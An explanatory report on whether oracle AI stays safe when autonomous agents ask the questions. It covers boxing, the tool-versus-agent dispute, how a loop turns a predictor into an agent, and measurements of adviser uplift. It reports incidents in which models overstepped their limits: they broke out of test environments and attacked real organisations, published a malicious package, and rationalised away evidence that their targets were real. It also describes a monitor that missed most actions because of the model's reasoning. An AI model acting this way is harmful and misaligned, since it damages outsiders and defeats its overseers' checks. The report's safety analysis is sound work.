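# Whether question-answering AI stays safe when the users are autonomous agents

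## What an oracle is, and what its human user was expected to do

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It doesn't send emails, run programs or move money. The idea grew out of a worry that an AI far more capable than people, acting on slightly wrong goals, could do great damage before anyone corrected it. An oracle seems to leave the acting to its users. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong. Most of the literature imagines a superintelligent oracle, but the word also fits weaker systems, such as a pocket calculator, which is a narrow oracle for arithmetic, or a chatbot without tools, which is a broad one.

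An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Most agents today combine a language model, which by itself only turns text into more text, with a scaffold. The scaffold is the program around the model that stores the goal, sends queries, runs tools such as a command line, and carries out the actions the model picks. An asking agent is an agent that queries an oracle while pursuing its goal. Some products already pair a model that does the task with a stronger one that only advises it.

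The classic arguments for the safety of oracles assume that a person asks the questions. Whether those arguments still hold when an agent asks depends on how much of the safety came from the person rather than the oracle.

### Why an oracle looked safer

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box* and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, summarises the reasons. The simplest reason an oracle might be safer is that an AI in a sealed box with a text terminal can gain power only through what it says to people, while an AI with access to a factory has countless other ways.

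A less obvious argument for oracles is that people with different values can agree on what makes one safe. If libertarians, communists, Kantians and environmentalists each built an autonomous AI that they regarded as safe, each group would have to build in most of its own values, and no group would accept another's machine. But they would all want a safe oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. In the companion paper's illustration, the difference between Hitler and Gandhi has no bearing on whether an oracle is safe. The paper uses Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest full description of something, as a rule of thumb for difficulty. A group's values take much longer to describe than "answer accurately", so by this measure a safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle.

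That is a good argument, but it depends on the user's values. An oracle that would serve Hitler and Gandhi equally well is only as safe as whoever is using it. Its builders can skip the long description of human values because a human user applies those values when deciding what to do with an answer. If an agent makes that decision instead, somebody has to write the description for the agent.

Designers can combine the box with other precautions, which *Risks and mitigation strategies* sorts into capability control (limits on what the oracle can touch, learn or output), motivational control (shaping its goals) and checks that catch bad behaviour early.

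The verdict was cautious mostly because of the person at the terminal. People can be persuaded, and a superintelligent oracle could offer them a world without disease. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tested this by playing a boxed AI against volunteer gatekeepers, who stood to earn $10 for keeping him in. He talked three out of five into letting him out. An oracle might also provide brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or become so useful that nobody dares turn it off. So the human in these papers is both a safeguard and a weak point, and replacing the human with an agent removes both.

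### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the oracle as one of four types, or "castes", of AI. Grace (2014) summarises the scheme for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of very long-range objectives. A tool, unlike the other three, is not goal-directed. For example, a route planner scores the possible routes and displays the best, but doesn't try to make the driver take any of them.

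The castes overlap. A genie that is only ever commanded to answer questions is an oracle, and an oracle that gives step-by-step instructions has the same effect as a genie once somebody follows them. Bostrom concluded that the castes differ in which precautions apply to them but hardly at all in what they ultimately make possible. The oracle's great advantage is that people can box it. Even so, he would not simply rank it safest, because it gives its operator a lot of power and offers little protection against a foolish or corrupt one.

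Grace suggests two scales underlying the four types. Goal-directedness is how far the AI acts on a set of preferences, and oversight is how far humans have a continuing say in what it does. An oracle that answers an agent may be just as goal-directed as one that answers a person, but with much less oversight. Grace also explains why people would give up that oversight. Human consent is slow and takes human labour, and well-overseen systems may be unable to compete with autonomous ones, especially where the oversight guards mostly against unlikely disasters.

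### Two claims to keep apart

"Oracles are safe" can mean that an oracle has no goals of its own or that nothing harmful follows from its answers. People easily confuse these two claims, which rest on different evidence.

Yudkowsky disputed even the claim about goals. According to LessWrong's summary, he argued that an oracle needs some process to select the few true beliefs from the many it could hold. Such a process is already pursuing something, and more computing power would help it. In the extreme case, an oracle might convert everything outside its box into computers before answering a hard question. The weak step in this argument is inferring that a process that selects true answers will act on the world to select them better, since a calculator selects true answers without doing so. It is still disputed whether a very capable system would act on the world in this way. Scientist AI,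 a recent proposal for a predictor without goals, is meant to avoid the problem by design.

Settling that dispute would not settle the claim about harm. An oracle with bad goals can still give a harmless answer, such as a mathematical proof. If a simple program checks every line, the oracle's motives don't affect whether the theorem is true. An accurate answer can also harm someone even if the oracle that gave it has no goals.

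### The jobs of the human user

None of these texts lists the user's duties, but nearly every part of them relies on the user, and together they imply six duties.

The user chooses the questions and reads the answers. Bostrom thought that the choice of questions, their order and the way people report the answers could matter a great deal, because people can misuse an oracle that works as intended. His case for preferring an oracle to a confined genie is that the user can ask for a blueprint instead of an action, which is an improvement only if someone looks at the blueprint.

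The user then has to notice when something is odd. *Risks and mitigation strategies* proposes checking a random sample of answers, chosen after the oracle has given them so that it cannot prepare for the check, and putting the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. Both methods produce warning signs that someone has to take seriously.

The user should also ask few questions and ask them slowly. Every extra answer is another chance for a hidden message or manipulation, so Bostrom advised restraint with any untrusted oracle. For the same reason, the companion paper considers limiting answers to "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

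Finally, the user was expected to decide whether to act on the oracle's answers and when to shut it down. An oracle's plan does nothing until someone carries it out, but a disastrous plan does the same harm whether the user or the oracle carries it out. The checks in the companion paper also depend on someone being willing to shut the system down after a bad result.

Suppose an online shop's nightly billing program crashes because the server's disk is full. Someone gives the oracle a listing of the disk and asks how to free forty gigabytes. The oracle replies, correctly, that no running program uses the folder called "archive" and that deleting it would free enough space. The folder also holds seven years of invoices that the shop must keep for the tax office, but the person didn't mention them in the question.

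| Job | When a programmer asks | When an agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Asks with the whole shop in mind, including the accountants | Asks whatever leads to a finished billing run, the goal stored in the scaffold |
| Reading the answer | Reads the explanation before the command | The scaffold passes the command on, and no person sees it |
| Noticing what is odd | Wonders why anyone kept forty gigabytes for no reason | Looks into the folder only if the task seems to call for it |
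| Asking few questions, slowly | Two or three in a morning | Hundreds in an hour, each built on the last answer |
| Deciding whether to act | Rings the accountants first | Answer and deletion are consecutive steps of one loop |
| Stopping | Gives up and buys a bigger disk | Continues until the billing runs or the budget is spent |

The right-hand column describes an agent with no extra precautions. A better agent might open the folder, see the invoices and leave them alone, and a better scaffold might require a person's approval before any deletion. In both cases the invoices survive because of the agent or the scaffold. The oracle gives the same accurate answer throughout and has no goal in giving it.

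### Three kinds of asking agent

How much the missing user matters depends on what has taken the user's place.

A well-behaved agent pursues the task it was given, stays within limits its operator would endorse, and stops or asks when it is unsure. It does most of the six jobs itself.

A hostile agent pursues harm, either because the person running it wants harm or because its own goals have gone wrong. Malicious people already run such agents. In November 2025, *Fortune* reported that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance.

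A careless agent has a legitimate task and no wish to hurt anyone, but causes harm while working on the task. This kind of agent is the most likely to be missed because nothing about its goal looks wrong. In one real case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own test records and published a first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on July 30. Its longer study in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth case.

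All four began as security exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that the public versions have.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's systems and stopped when it realised they were real. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from earlier points in the record, it usually carried on. An early version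 of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort the task.

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September it withdrew much of that judgment and identified two faults in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning, meaning they read the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, meaning they continued the task even when this could do harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four cases, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what had happened.

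None of these incidents involved an oracle. The models used their own tools and had been told to attack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but is unsure how common the fault is. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. The problem is not limited to one company or one bad configuration. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during testing. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute, where the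 testers had deliberately switched on internet access.

The most telling result for the six jobs comes from an experiment on noticing. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during its attack, one at a time and without the history. The fresh copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real, so the model was able to notice this but made poor use of that ability in the middle of the task.

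A second AI with no stake in the task could do the reading instead. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the records of the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But it caught the internal research model's attack only because that model had written down the harm it was causing, so neither showing the monitor the reasoning nor hiding it would have worked for both models.

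## How a loop around a question-answering system becomes an agent

An oracle doesn't pursue goals on its own, but a programmer can wrap it in a few lines of code to make a system that does. This is easiest to see with a predictor, an oracle that answers with probabilities, including the probability of an outcome if someone takes a given action.

### The construction, step by step

The scaffold stores a goal, written as an event that either happens or doesn't, and a history of everything the system has done and observed so far. Then it repeats five steps:

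1. List some candidate actions.
2. For each one, ask the predictor for P(goal | do(action), history). This is the probability of reaching the goal if the scaffold carries out that action, given the history.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the action and its result to the history.
5. Stop if the goal has happened or the budget has run out. Otherwise return to step 1.

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. It separates carrying out an action from learning that someone has carried it out. Administrators usually look inside an archive before deleting it, so few of the servers where someone has deleted an archive have lost anything important. A predictor that ignored the "do" would apply that record to a program that deletes an archive without looking, and would rate the deletion as safer than it is.

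In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter asked whether a system that predicts a plan's outcome should assume that people carry out the plan or only that the computer outputs it. The two assumptions can give very different probabilities because people may ignore a plan they have read. In the loop, the probabilities are nearly the same because the scaffold carries out whichever plan scores highest.

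The loop as a whole can plan ahead even though no single step does. When only two actions remain, the best choice for the last one is the action with the highest probability of reaching the goal. For the action before that, an accurate predictor's probabilities already account for the scaffold choosing well afterwards, so the highest-scoring action starts the best two-step plan. The same reasoning extends back over any number of steps. With a perfect predictor, the loop therefore takes the course most likely to reach the goal among those its candidate lists allow. Real predictors make errors, and always choosing the top score tends to select actions whose scores are too high.

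### Three actions and an unasked question

Take the online shop whose billing program crashed on a full disk. The goal in the scaffold is that the billing run finishes by six in the morning. The history contains the error message and a listing of folders with their sizes, but nothing about what is in them. The scaffold has three candidates:

| Action | Chance that billing finishes by six | Chance that the shop loses records it needs |
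|---|---|---|
| Compress old log files | 0.2 | about 0 |
| Move old backups to another server | 0.5 | about 0 |
| Delete the "archive" folder | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The scaffold queries the predictor only about the billing run. It gets 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and deletes the folder. The predictor would have returned the 0.3 just as accurately, but none of the five steps includes a query for it.

The loop also won't open the folder first. Looking inside uses up a step and can't make the billing run more likely to finish, so that action never gets the top score. Information that bears only on harm doesn't raise an action's score.

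Yudkowsky had raised the underlying problem in 2008 in *Dreams of Friendliness*, where he asked whether an oracle considers the consequences of answering, and whether it cares enough about them to warn the user that something of value is about to be lost. A pure predictor does neither, and to give the right warnings unprompted, it would need an account of which consequences people want to hear about. That account is the long description of human values that the oracle's builders hoped to avoid writing.

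The obvious fix is to add a second question about harm. If the scaffold rejects any action with more than a 0.1 chance of losing records, it moves the backups instead, which has a 0.5 chance of success. It could also score each action as P(goal) − λ·P(harm), where λ is how bad the harm is compared with how good a finished billing run is. Deletion then scores 0.7 − 0.3λ and moving the backups scores 0.5, so deletion scores lower only if λ is greater than two thirds.

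Somebody has to choose λ or the threshold and decide what counts as harm. "Losing records the shop needs" is easy to write once you know about the invoices. A programmer worried about the website might instead have asked for the chance that the website goes down, and the predictor would have correctly answered that it was about 0 for all three.

Existing formal measures can also miss this kind of harm. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026), a mathematical treatment of programs that consult AI systems, defines "goal loss" as an action that makes a previously achievable goal unachievable unless the system can backtrack. Deleting the invoices doesn't count as goal loss, because the billing run can still finish and the tax records were never part of the task.

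Now suppose the deletion frees forty gigabytes and the billing program crashes again, this time on a damaged customer record. The scaffold adds this to the history and draws up new candidates, such as repairing the record, skipping that customer or switching off the check that caught the damage. The system looks persistent and resourceful from outside, although nobody trained the predictor to persist. The system keeps going because of step 5, and it finds new options because the predictor gets the same question again with a longer history.

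### The dispute over tool AI

People were arguing about step 3 well before anyone could build a capable version of this loop. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps.

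In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then summarises the result for a user, while the agent executes the action. In nearly all existing software, programmers can separate the calculation from what is done with its result, so he expected that they could also build a very intelligent system that only displays the result. He distinguished such a tool from the usual picture of an oracle as an agent trapped in a box, because the tool would have no motive to deceive anyone or to escape.

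This is a decent argument about deception, but a much weaker argument that tools stay tools, because if one programmer can replace "execute" with "summarise", another can change it back. Someone pointed out in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a LessWrong thread about the essay, that if planning can be separated from what follows it, replacing "display the plan" with "execute the plan" turns any tool into an agent.

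Karnofsky knew that some software has an agent mode. When people told him that developers would build agents to win a race for power, he answered that this called for security measures against launching unsafe agents, and that a developer so reckless would be unlikely to apply a theory of friendly AI. His answer is reasonable for a laboratory in a race, but it fits the online shop badly, because the shop just wants its bills sent and doesn't think of itself as launching an agent.

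Karnofsky's essay describes a process that could gradually turn a tool into an agent. A tool may need more data, and collecting data is a kind of action. He suggested that people approve the tool's proposals to collect data at first, and that programmers remove particular steps of human review once it's clear that those steps work as intended. Each removal could be sensible, but after enough of them the tool would be collecting data like an agent.

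Yudkowsky's reply, also from 2012, was mostly about what goes on inside the tool. He argued that the simple phrase "just show the plan" covers four parts that nobody knew how to build: working out what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding a good plan without checking every possible action, and explaining the plan to a person. A system that selects explanations for their effect on the user's beliefs is already choosing actions by their results. People also can't check some answers, such as a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a cancer-curing protein. He also doubted that software naturally takes the form of an adviser, since computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without a user's approval.

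When a scaffold queries the system, the answer is just a number or a command, without an explanation, because no person has to be persuaded. This mostly removes both the danger Yudkowsky saw in explanations designed for people and the protection Karnofsky expected from them.

The essayist Gwern thought economic pressure would turn tool AIs into agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about bottlenecks. If a person accounts for a share *s* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make it at most 1/*s* times faster. In a trading system where the human overseer causes half the delay, no improvement to the algorithm can more than double the speed. In the shop, suppose each decision takes the software one minute and the person nine. An infinitely fast predictor would make the process about 11% faster, while removing the person would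 make it ten times faster.

People can also become the weaker half of the team. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which players use chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and had the program check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

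Gwern considered it more important that agents are also better at thinking. An agent can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which examples to learn from. An agent that takes no actions is a tool, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. Gwern notes that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This argument also covers only performance, so an agent could outperform a tool and still delete invoices.

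The loop captures all of an agent's economic advantage, because it removes the person, but only some of its advantage in intelligence. A scaffold can decide which log file to read next, but it can't choose what the developer trained the predictor on. A company that already has a good tool can therefore get much of the benefit Gwern described without building a new kind of AI. Karnofsky was roughly right about the component, because the language models at the core of today's agents don't act by themselves, but Gwern was right that people would make agents out of them.

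### Does a short loop remove the barrier?

Steve Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, drew the opposite lesson from the economic pressure, arguing that however safe an AI people learn to build, someone will always be tempted to build a more powerful and less safe one. He concluded that society has to agree to stop somewhere, and that oracles are a good place to stop because they could still deliver most of the benefits, including new technology and better decisions. Oracles could also advise on how to build better oracles, with people making the changes.

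He gave two reasons why this agreement would be easier to keep than one that permitted safe agents. The first was a technical barrier, since a rogue employee at a laboratory with a well-behaved agent only has to switch off the code that makes it ask permission, while one at a laboratory with only an oracle has more work to do. The second was that a rule allowing the most capable AIs only to display pixels on a screen is simple, and outside auditors might be able to check it, whereas a rule about how much impact an agent may have would be vague.

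Byrnes offered all this with low confidence. He conceded that the barrier was "probably not that high" and that its height would depend on how developers built the oracle and controlled access to it. In 2022 he added a note that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking. The argument is still worth testing because many people who find oracles reassuring rely on something like it.

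The rogue employee needs a loop, a way to carry out actions and a good predictor. The loop has five steps, and any programmer could write it in an afternoon. Carrying out actions is no harder, because a command line already accepts text. The employee couldn't easily build a good predictor, but the laboratory already has. The remaining obstacle is the number of questions. A loop that considers 20 candidates, asks two questions about each and runs for 200 steps sends 8,000 questions. Typing them at one a minute would take a person more than five days without sleep, but sending them through a programming interface that handles ten a second would take about 13 minutes.

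A short loop removes the barrier between answering questions and acting for any competent oracle that accepts automated queries. Keeping the oracle in a locked room with one terminal and a daily quota preserves most of that barrier. The protection comes from the access rules, since the oracle is the same in both cases. A weak predictor would also make a weak agent, but that protection shrinks as the oracle improves. There are now measurements of how much of an oracle's ability passes to an agent through its answers.

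The pixel rule has a similar gap. An auditor could inspect the oracle and find that it only displays text, while a customer's program reads the text and acts on it. To catch this, the auditor would have to inspect the customers too. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that even a human who technically remains in the loop may not make much difference in practice, especially where speed matters.

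### Building ability from many small questions

Combining answers to many small questions can also be a safety strategy. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, wanted to build great ability this way. In 2016 he described an idealised version called HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question by putting sub-questions to a machine, which answers each one exactly as that person would if they had the same machine to consult, and so on.

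If each question leads to five sub-questions and the process stops three levels below the top, it produces 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 answers, each simple enough for an ordinary person to give. Christiano proposed HCH as a precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment". Nobody can build HCH as defined, so he also defined versions that use a real predictor to guess what the person would say.

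Amplification is Christiano's plan for approximating HCH through training. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of the current model. Developers train the next version to give those answers directly, the person then works with copies of the improved version, and the cycle repeats. Christiano didn't claim to know that it would work. He suspected that the prediction-based version would be less capable than the predictor inside it. He also thought that a more cautious person would make the whole system safer but less capable.

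Unlike the loop, HCH produces an answer and stops, with no stored goal and no actions. But if someone makes the top question "Which of these three actions is most likely to get the billing run finished?" and puts the answer into step 3, the result is an agent again. It would probably be a better agent, because somewhere among 156 answers, a sensible person is quite likely to ask what is in the archive folder. That safeguard lasts as long as each point in the tree is occupied by a careful person or a faithful imitation of one. If a developer saves money by substituting a model trained to finish tasks quickly, the safeguard is lost, even though the tree's structure is unchanged.

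In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) took a hopeful view based on software engineering practice. He expected highly capable AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task, with agents as one product among many. These services include translation and models that predict the likely outcome of an action in a given situation, or whether people would be likely to approve of an outcome.

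Drexler argued that a system made of rational agents need not itself act like one agent with one goal. He called the case for the opposite view, which people often assume, extraordinarily weak. There is no standard way to add up the goals of several agents, and services can compete or criticise each other's proposals. A client can also deal with one service and then with its rival, which makes no sense if both are parts of a single agent. A fixed function, such as a predictor that never changes between calls, can't negotiate or adapt its behaviour to another system's purpose, so it's hard to see how it would collude.

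Drexler shows that composed services needn't become an agent, but he also says that they can, and that they could even form the kind of unified general agent he thought unnecessary. He says there is "no bright line" between agents and non-agents. One of his examples is a car that drives to a destination chosen by the user and steers partly by predicting human approval and disapproval, which makes it a predictor inside a loop with a goal. This example is fairly reassuring because the car has one destination and takes into account an estimate of what people would object to. Drexler considered systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, particularly difficult, and he expected that people might well build them.

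### Where the agency lies

The predictor in the shop doesn't have the goal of completing the billing run, and the scaffold doesn't distinguish log files from legal records. Yet the system they form acts as if its goal were to send the bills. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that developers in advanced reinforcement learning also get a goal-directed system by combining parts that aren't agents.

That paper starts from the idea that an agent chooses an action because it expects the action to lead to an outcome it desires. This suggests testing for agency by changing what the actions lead to and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Suppose deleting files no longer frees any space. If this appears in the history, the predictor's figure for deletion drops and the scaffold moves the backups instead. The whole system passes the test because it has adapted to the new consequences of its actions.

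The predictor alone needs a different version of the test, because its only action is giving an answer. Suppose its operators decide to double its computing power whenever it answers 0.7, and nothing changes at the shop. A predictor without goals would keep giving the same answers, but one that drifted towards 0.7 would be pursuing something. So we can use the test to find agency in the whole system and, separately, to check whether the predictor has any.

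*Agents and Devices* (2018) compares how well a goal and a mechanical description each explain a record of behaviour. It models an imperfect agent as one that chooses a best action with probability 1 − ε. As a rough illustration, suppose the shop's system makes ten choices among three actions and picks the best one for the billing run every time. With ε at 0.1, an agent pursuing that goal would do this with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A device that chose at random would do it with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. The record is therefore about 20,000 times more likely under the goal than under random choice, though a full comparison would also have to account for other possible goals and devices. Assuming a goal does not help explain the predictor's own record, which is a list of questions and probabilities.

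A loop can turn a good enough predictor into an agent, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to do the reverse, extracting a predictor from an agent by watching what it chooses. The method requires an agent that accepts a wide range of goals. An experimenter offers it two tasks that begin with different moves: make some transition happen at most *k* times in *n* attempts, or make it happen more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the task that is more likely to succeed. The experimenter varies *k* to find the point at which the agent switches tasks. If it switches when *k* is near 70 out of 100 attempts, the agent is behaving as though the transition has a probability of about 0.7 on each attempt. A good enough general agent therefore contains a predictor that an experimenter can recover from its choices.

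Wang makes the question of location more exact. A stationary oracle draws its answer to a given query from the same distribution every time, and a directing machine writes the queries, reads the answers and decides when to stop. The shop's predictor and scaffold fit these descriptions. What Wang calls an agentic oracle can pursue a goal on its own between query and answer, or has access to an environment such as a database, or both. (By this report's definition that makes it an agent rather than an oracle.)

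Wang proves that a directing program can bring about the same changes in the environment as an agentic oracle, with the same probabilities, given a complete description of how the agentic oracle uses a stationary one, including its rules, starting state and internal queries. The program runs the description and puts the internal queries to the stationary oracle. The proof proceeds turn by turn. If the two systems have matched so far, they have the same state and history, so the next answer and action match too. Someone watching only the environment couldn't tell whether the agency was inside the answering system or in a program around it, but someone with access to the program could.

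### Goals that someone can read

The best reply to the worry about loops is that people can read a scaffold, which makes it a good place for the agency if the agency has to be somewhere. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which sets out the Scientist AI proposal, puts any agency the system needs into "explicit, auditable scaffolding code" and uses the predictor to gate what that code does. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. The system compares predictions about the patch with fixed safety thresholds, then permits the installation, asks for more checks or human approval, or falls back on a safer option.

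An auditor can find the line in the shop's loop that contains the goal and the line that sets the budget. The shop can add the question about lost records, forbid deletion, or require a person's approval for anything irreversible. Nobody can do the same for a goal spread across the billions of numbers inside a trained model.

Even here, an auditor who reads the goal can miss a problem. "The billing run finishes by six" is clear and looks harmless. The trouble arose because the goal didn't mention the invoices, and an auditor would notice that only if they thought of the invoices themselves.

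The reply fails more seriously when the scaffold is a trained model, as it largely is in most current agents. A language model lists the candidate actions, selects one and generates the next question, while the readable code passes text back and forth. The stored goal is then more text for the model to interpret. In Anthropic's four incidents, nobody could have told from the assigned goal that the models would explain away the evidence that they were attacking real systems.

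The goal may not come from a person. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), hundreds of AI agents in the Hugging Face incident adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site. Reading every human-written instruction would not have revealed this goal.

Wang's theorem doesn't apply in the same circumstances, because it requires the full description of the agentic system. Wang calls this assumption strong and often unrealistic for deployed products. These may rely on private tools, private memory and models that outsiders can't reach, so that the caller sees only the final answer and perhaps the amount charged.

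A company can still keep part of the scaffold as fixed code that sends every action to the predictor with a question about harm, so the model can't skip the check. This helps, but the predictor's estimate depends on how the scaffold describes the action. If the model generates a report that it has checked the archive and found only duplicates, and the code copies that report into the history as fact, the predictor may estimate the chance of losing needed records at 0.02 instead of 0.3, and the deletion goes through.

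## How much ability an agent gains by consulting a stronger model

Since April 2026, developers have been able to buy an agent and an oracle as a pair. Anthropic's advisor tool lets a cheaper model, the executor, carry out a task with guidance from a stronger model, the adviser. The executor runs the tools, reads the results and writes the final output. The adviser has no tools and only guides the executor, so in this role it counts as an oracle, although customers also use the same models as agents. Researchers can use such a pair to measure uplift, which is how much more an agent can do when it may consult another model than when it works alone.

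Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a small model runs the task and consults a larger one when it reaches a decision it can't reasonably make alone. The larger model returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, usually in 400 to 700 tokens (roughly 300 to 500 words). The announcement contrasts this with a more common arrangement, in which a large model divides up the work and hands the pieces to smaller ones.

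### One consultation, step by step

The current documentation, Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, describes what happens in a call:

1. The executor calls the adviser as it would any other tool, but the input is always empty.
2. Anthropic's server sends the adviser the full transcript. This includes the developer's instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the earlier conversation, every tool result and whatever the executor has written so far in the current turn.
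3. The adviser produces its advice, following instructions that Anthropic supplies. The server drops the adviser's reasoning and keeps only the advice.
4. The server adds the advice to the executor's context, and the executor continues with the task.

The executor calls the adviser with an empty input, so it chooses when to ask for help but not the question, which a human user would choose. The adviser has to work out from the transcript what help is needed, though the transcript can still contain a question. For example, Anthropic suggests telling the executor that if its evidence contradicts the advice, it should describe the conflict and call the adviser again. A developer can also address the adviser in the user's message, for instance to ask for fewer than 80 words.

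Sending an adviser the whole transcript would probably help the online shop. The predictor in the loop received a narrow question about the billing run and returned a number. An adviser would also receive the folder listing and a record showing that nobody had opened the "archive" folder, so it could suggest looking inside before deleting anything. But it couldn't open the folder itself, and the executor could ignore the suggestion.

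With some adviser models, the developer can't read the advice. Claude Opus 4.8 returns plain text, while the newer Opus 5.5 returns an encrypted block. The developer's program sends this block back with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it and puts the advice in the executor's prompt. The developer can still see that a consultation took place, what it cost and what the executor did next. The best argument for a loop is that people can read its scaffold, but encryption hides part of the planning. A developer who wants to audit the advice can choose Opus 4.8, though it is an older model.

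Bostrom advises asking an untrusted oracle few questions, but the default settings don't limit the number of calls. Anthropic's guidance is mostly about getting executors to ask often enough. For coding, it recommends two or three calls per task, including one after the executor has looked around but before it commits to an approach, and another after it has written the files and run the tests.

### What Anthropic measured

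The largest gain in the announcement came on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 19.7% correctly alone and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as its adviser. Anthropic gave each system one attempt at each of 1,266 problems, with the same web tools and with extended reasoning switched off. Chance can't plausibly explain a 21.5-point difference across that many problems. The advised Haiku still scored 29% lower than the mid-sized Sonnet model working alone, which implies that Sonnet scored about 58%, but the advised Haiku cost 85% less per task.

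The gain was much smaller for a stronger executor. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software problems in nine programming languages, Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.7 points from an Opus 4.6 adviser, and the cost per task fell by 11.9%. Anthropic averaged these scores over five trials of 300 problems. Without the adviser, Sonnet used extended reasoning. With the adviser, it had reasoning switched off and followed a special coding prompt, so the 2.7-point gain reflects all three changes combined.

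Among newer models, Sonnet 5 with a Fable 5 adviser came within 10% of Fable 5's own score on SWE-bench Pro, a set of harder software tasks, at 63% of the price, according to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* gives the score as about 92% of Fable 5's, with roughly one consultation per task.

Measuring how much an agent gains from a stronger adviser requires the agent's score without advice as well as the adviser's own score. For example, if Sonnet 5 reaches 92% of Fable 5's score with Fable 5's advice, the gain depends on how well Sonnet 5 does alone. If it would have reached 80% without help, the advice closed 60% of the gap between the two models. If it would have reached 90%, the advice closed only 20%.

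### The share of the gap recovered

In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) reported scores for Gemini 3 Flash alone, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, and Flash with Pro as its adviser. Both are Google models. In the third setup, Flash carried out the task and could consult Pro up to four times. Pro received the full record of the task and returned written guidance, but it couldn't run tools or submit an answer.

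Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that advice recovers:

share recovered = (advised executor − executor alone) / (adviser alone − executor alone)

The share of the performance gap between executor and adviser that advice recovers is 0 if the advice adds nothing and 1 if the advised executor does as well as the adviser. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real faults in open-source software, the executor alone solved 18% of tasks, the advised executor 48% and the adviser 62%. The share recovered is (48 − 18) / (62 − 18), or about 68%.

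| Benchmark | Executor alone | Executor with advice | Adviser alone | Share of gap recovered | Cost as a share of adviser alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 18.0% | 48.0% | 62.0% | 68% | 48% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 21.3% | 34.7% | 51.3% | 44% | 41% |
| τ²-bench Telecom (customer service) | 72.5% | 93.3% | 98.3% | 81% | 35% |

The advice recovered the largest share of the gap in customer service, 81%, but added only about 21 points there because the executor was already good. It added 30 points on the software tasks.

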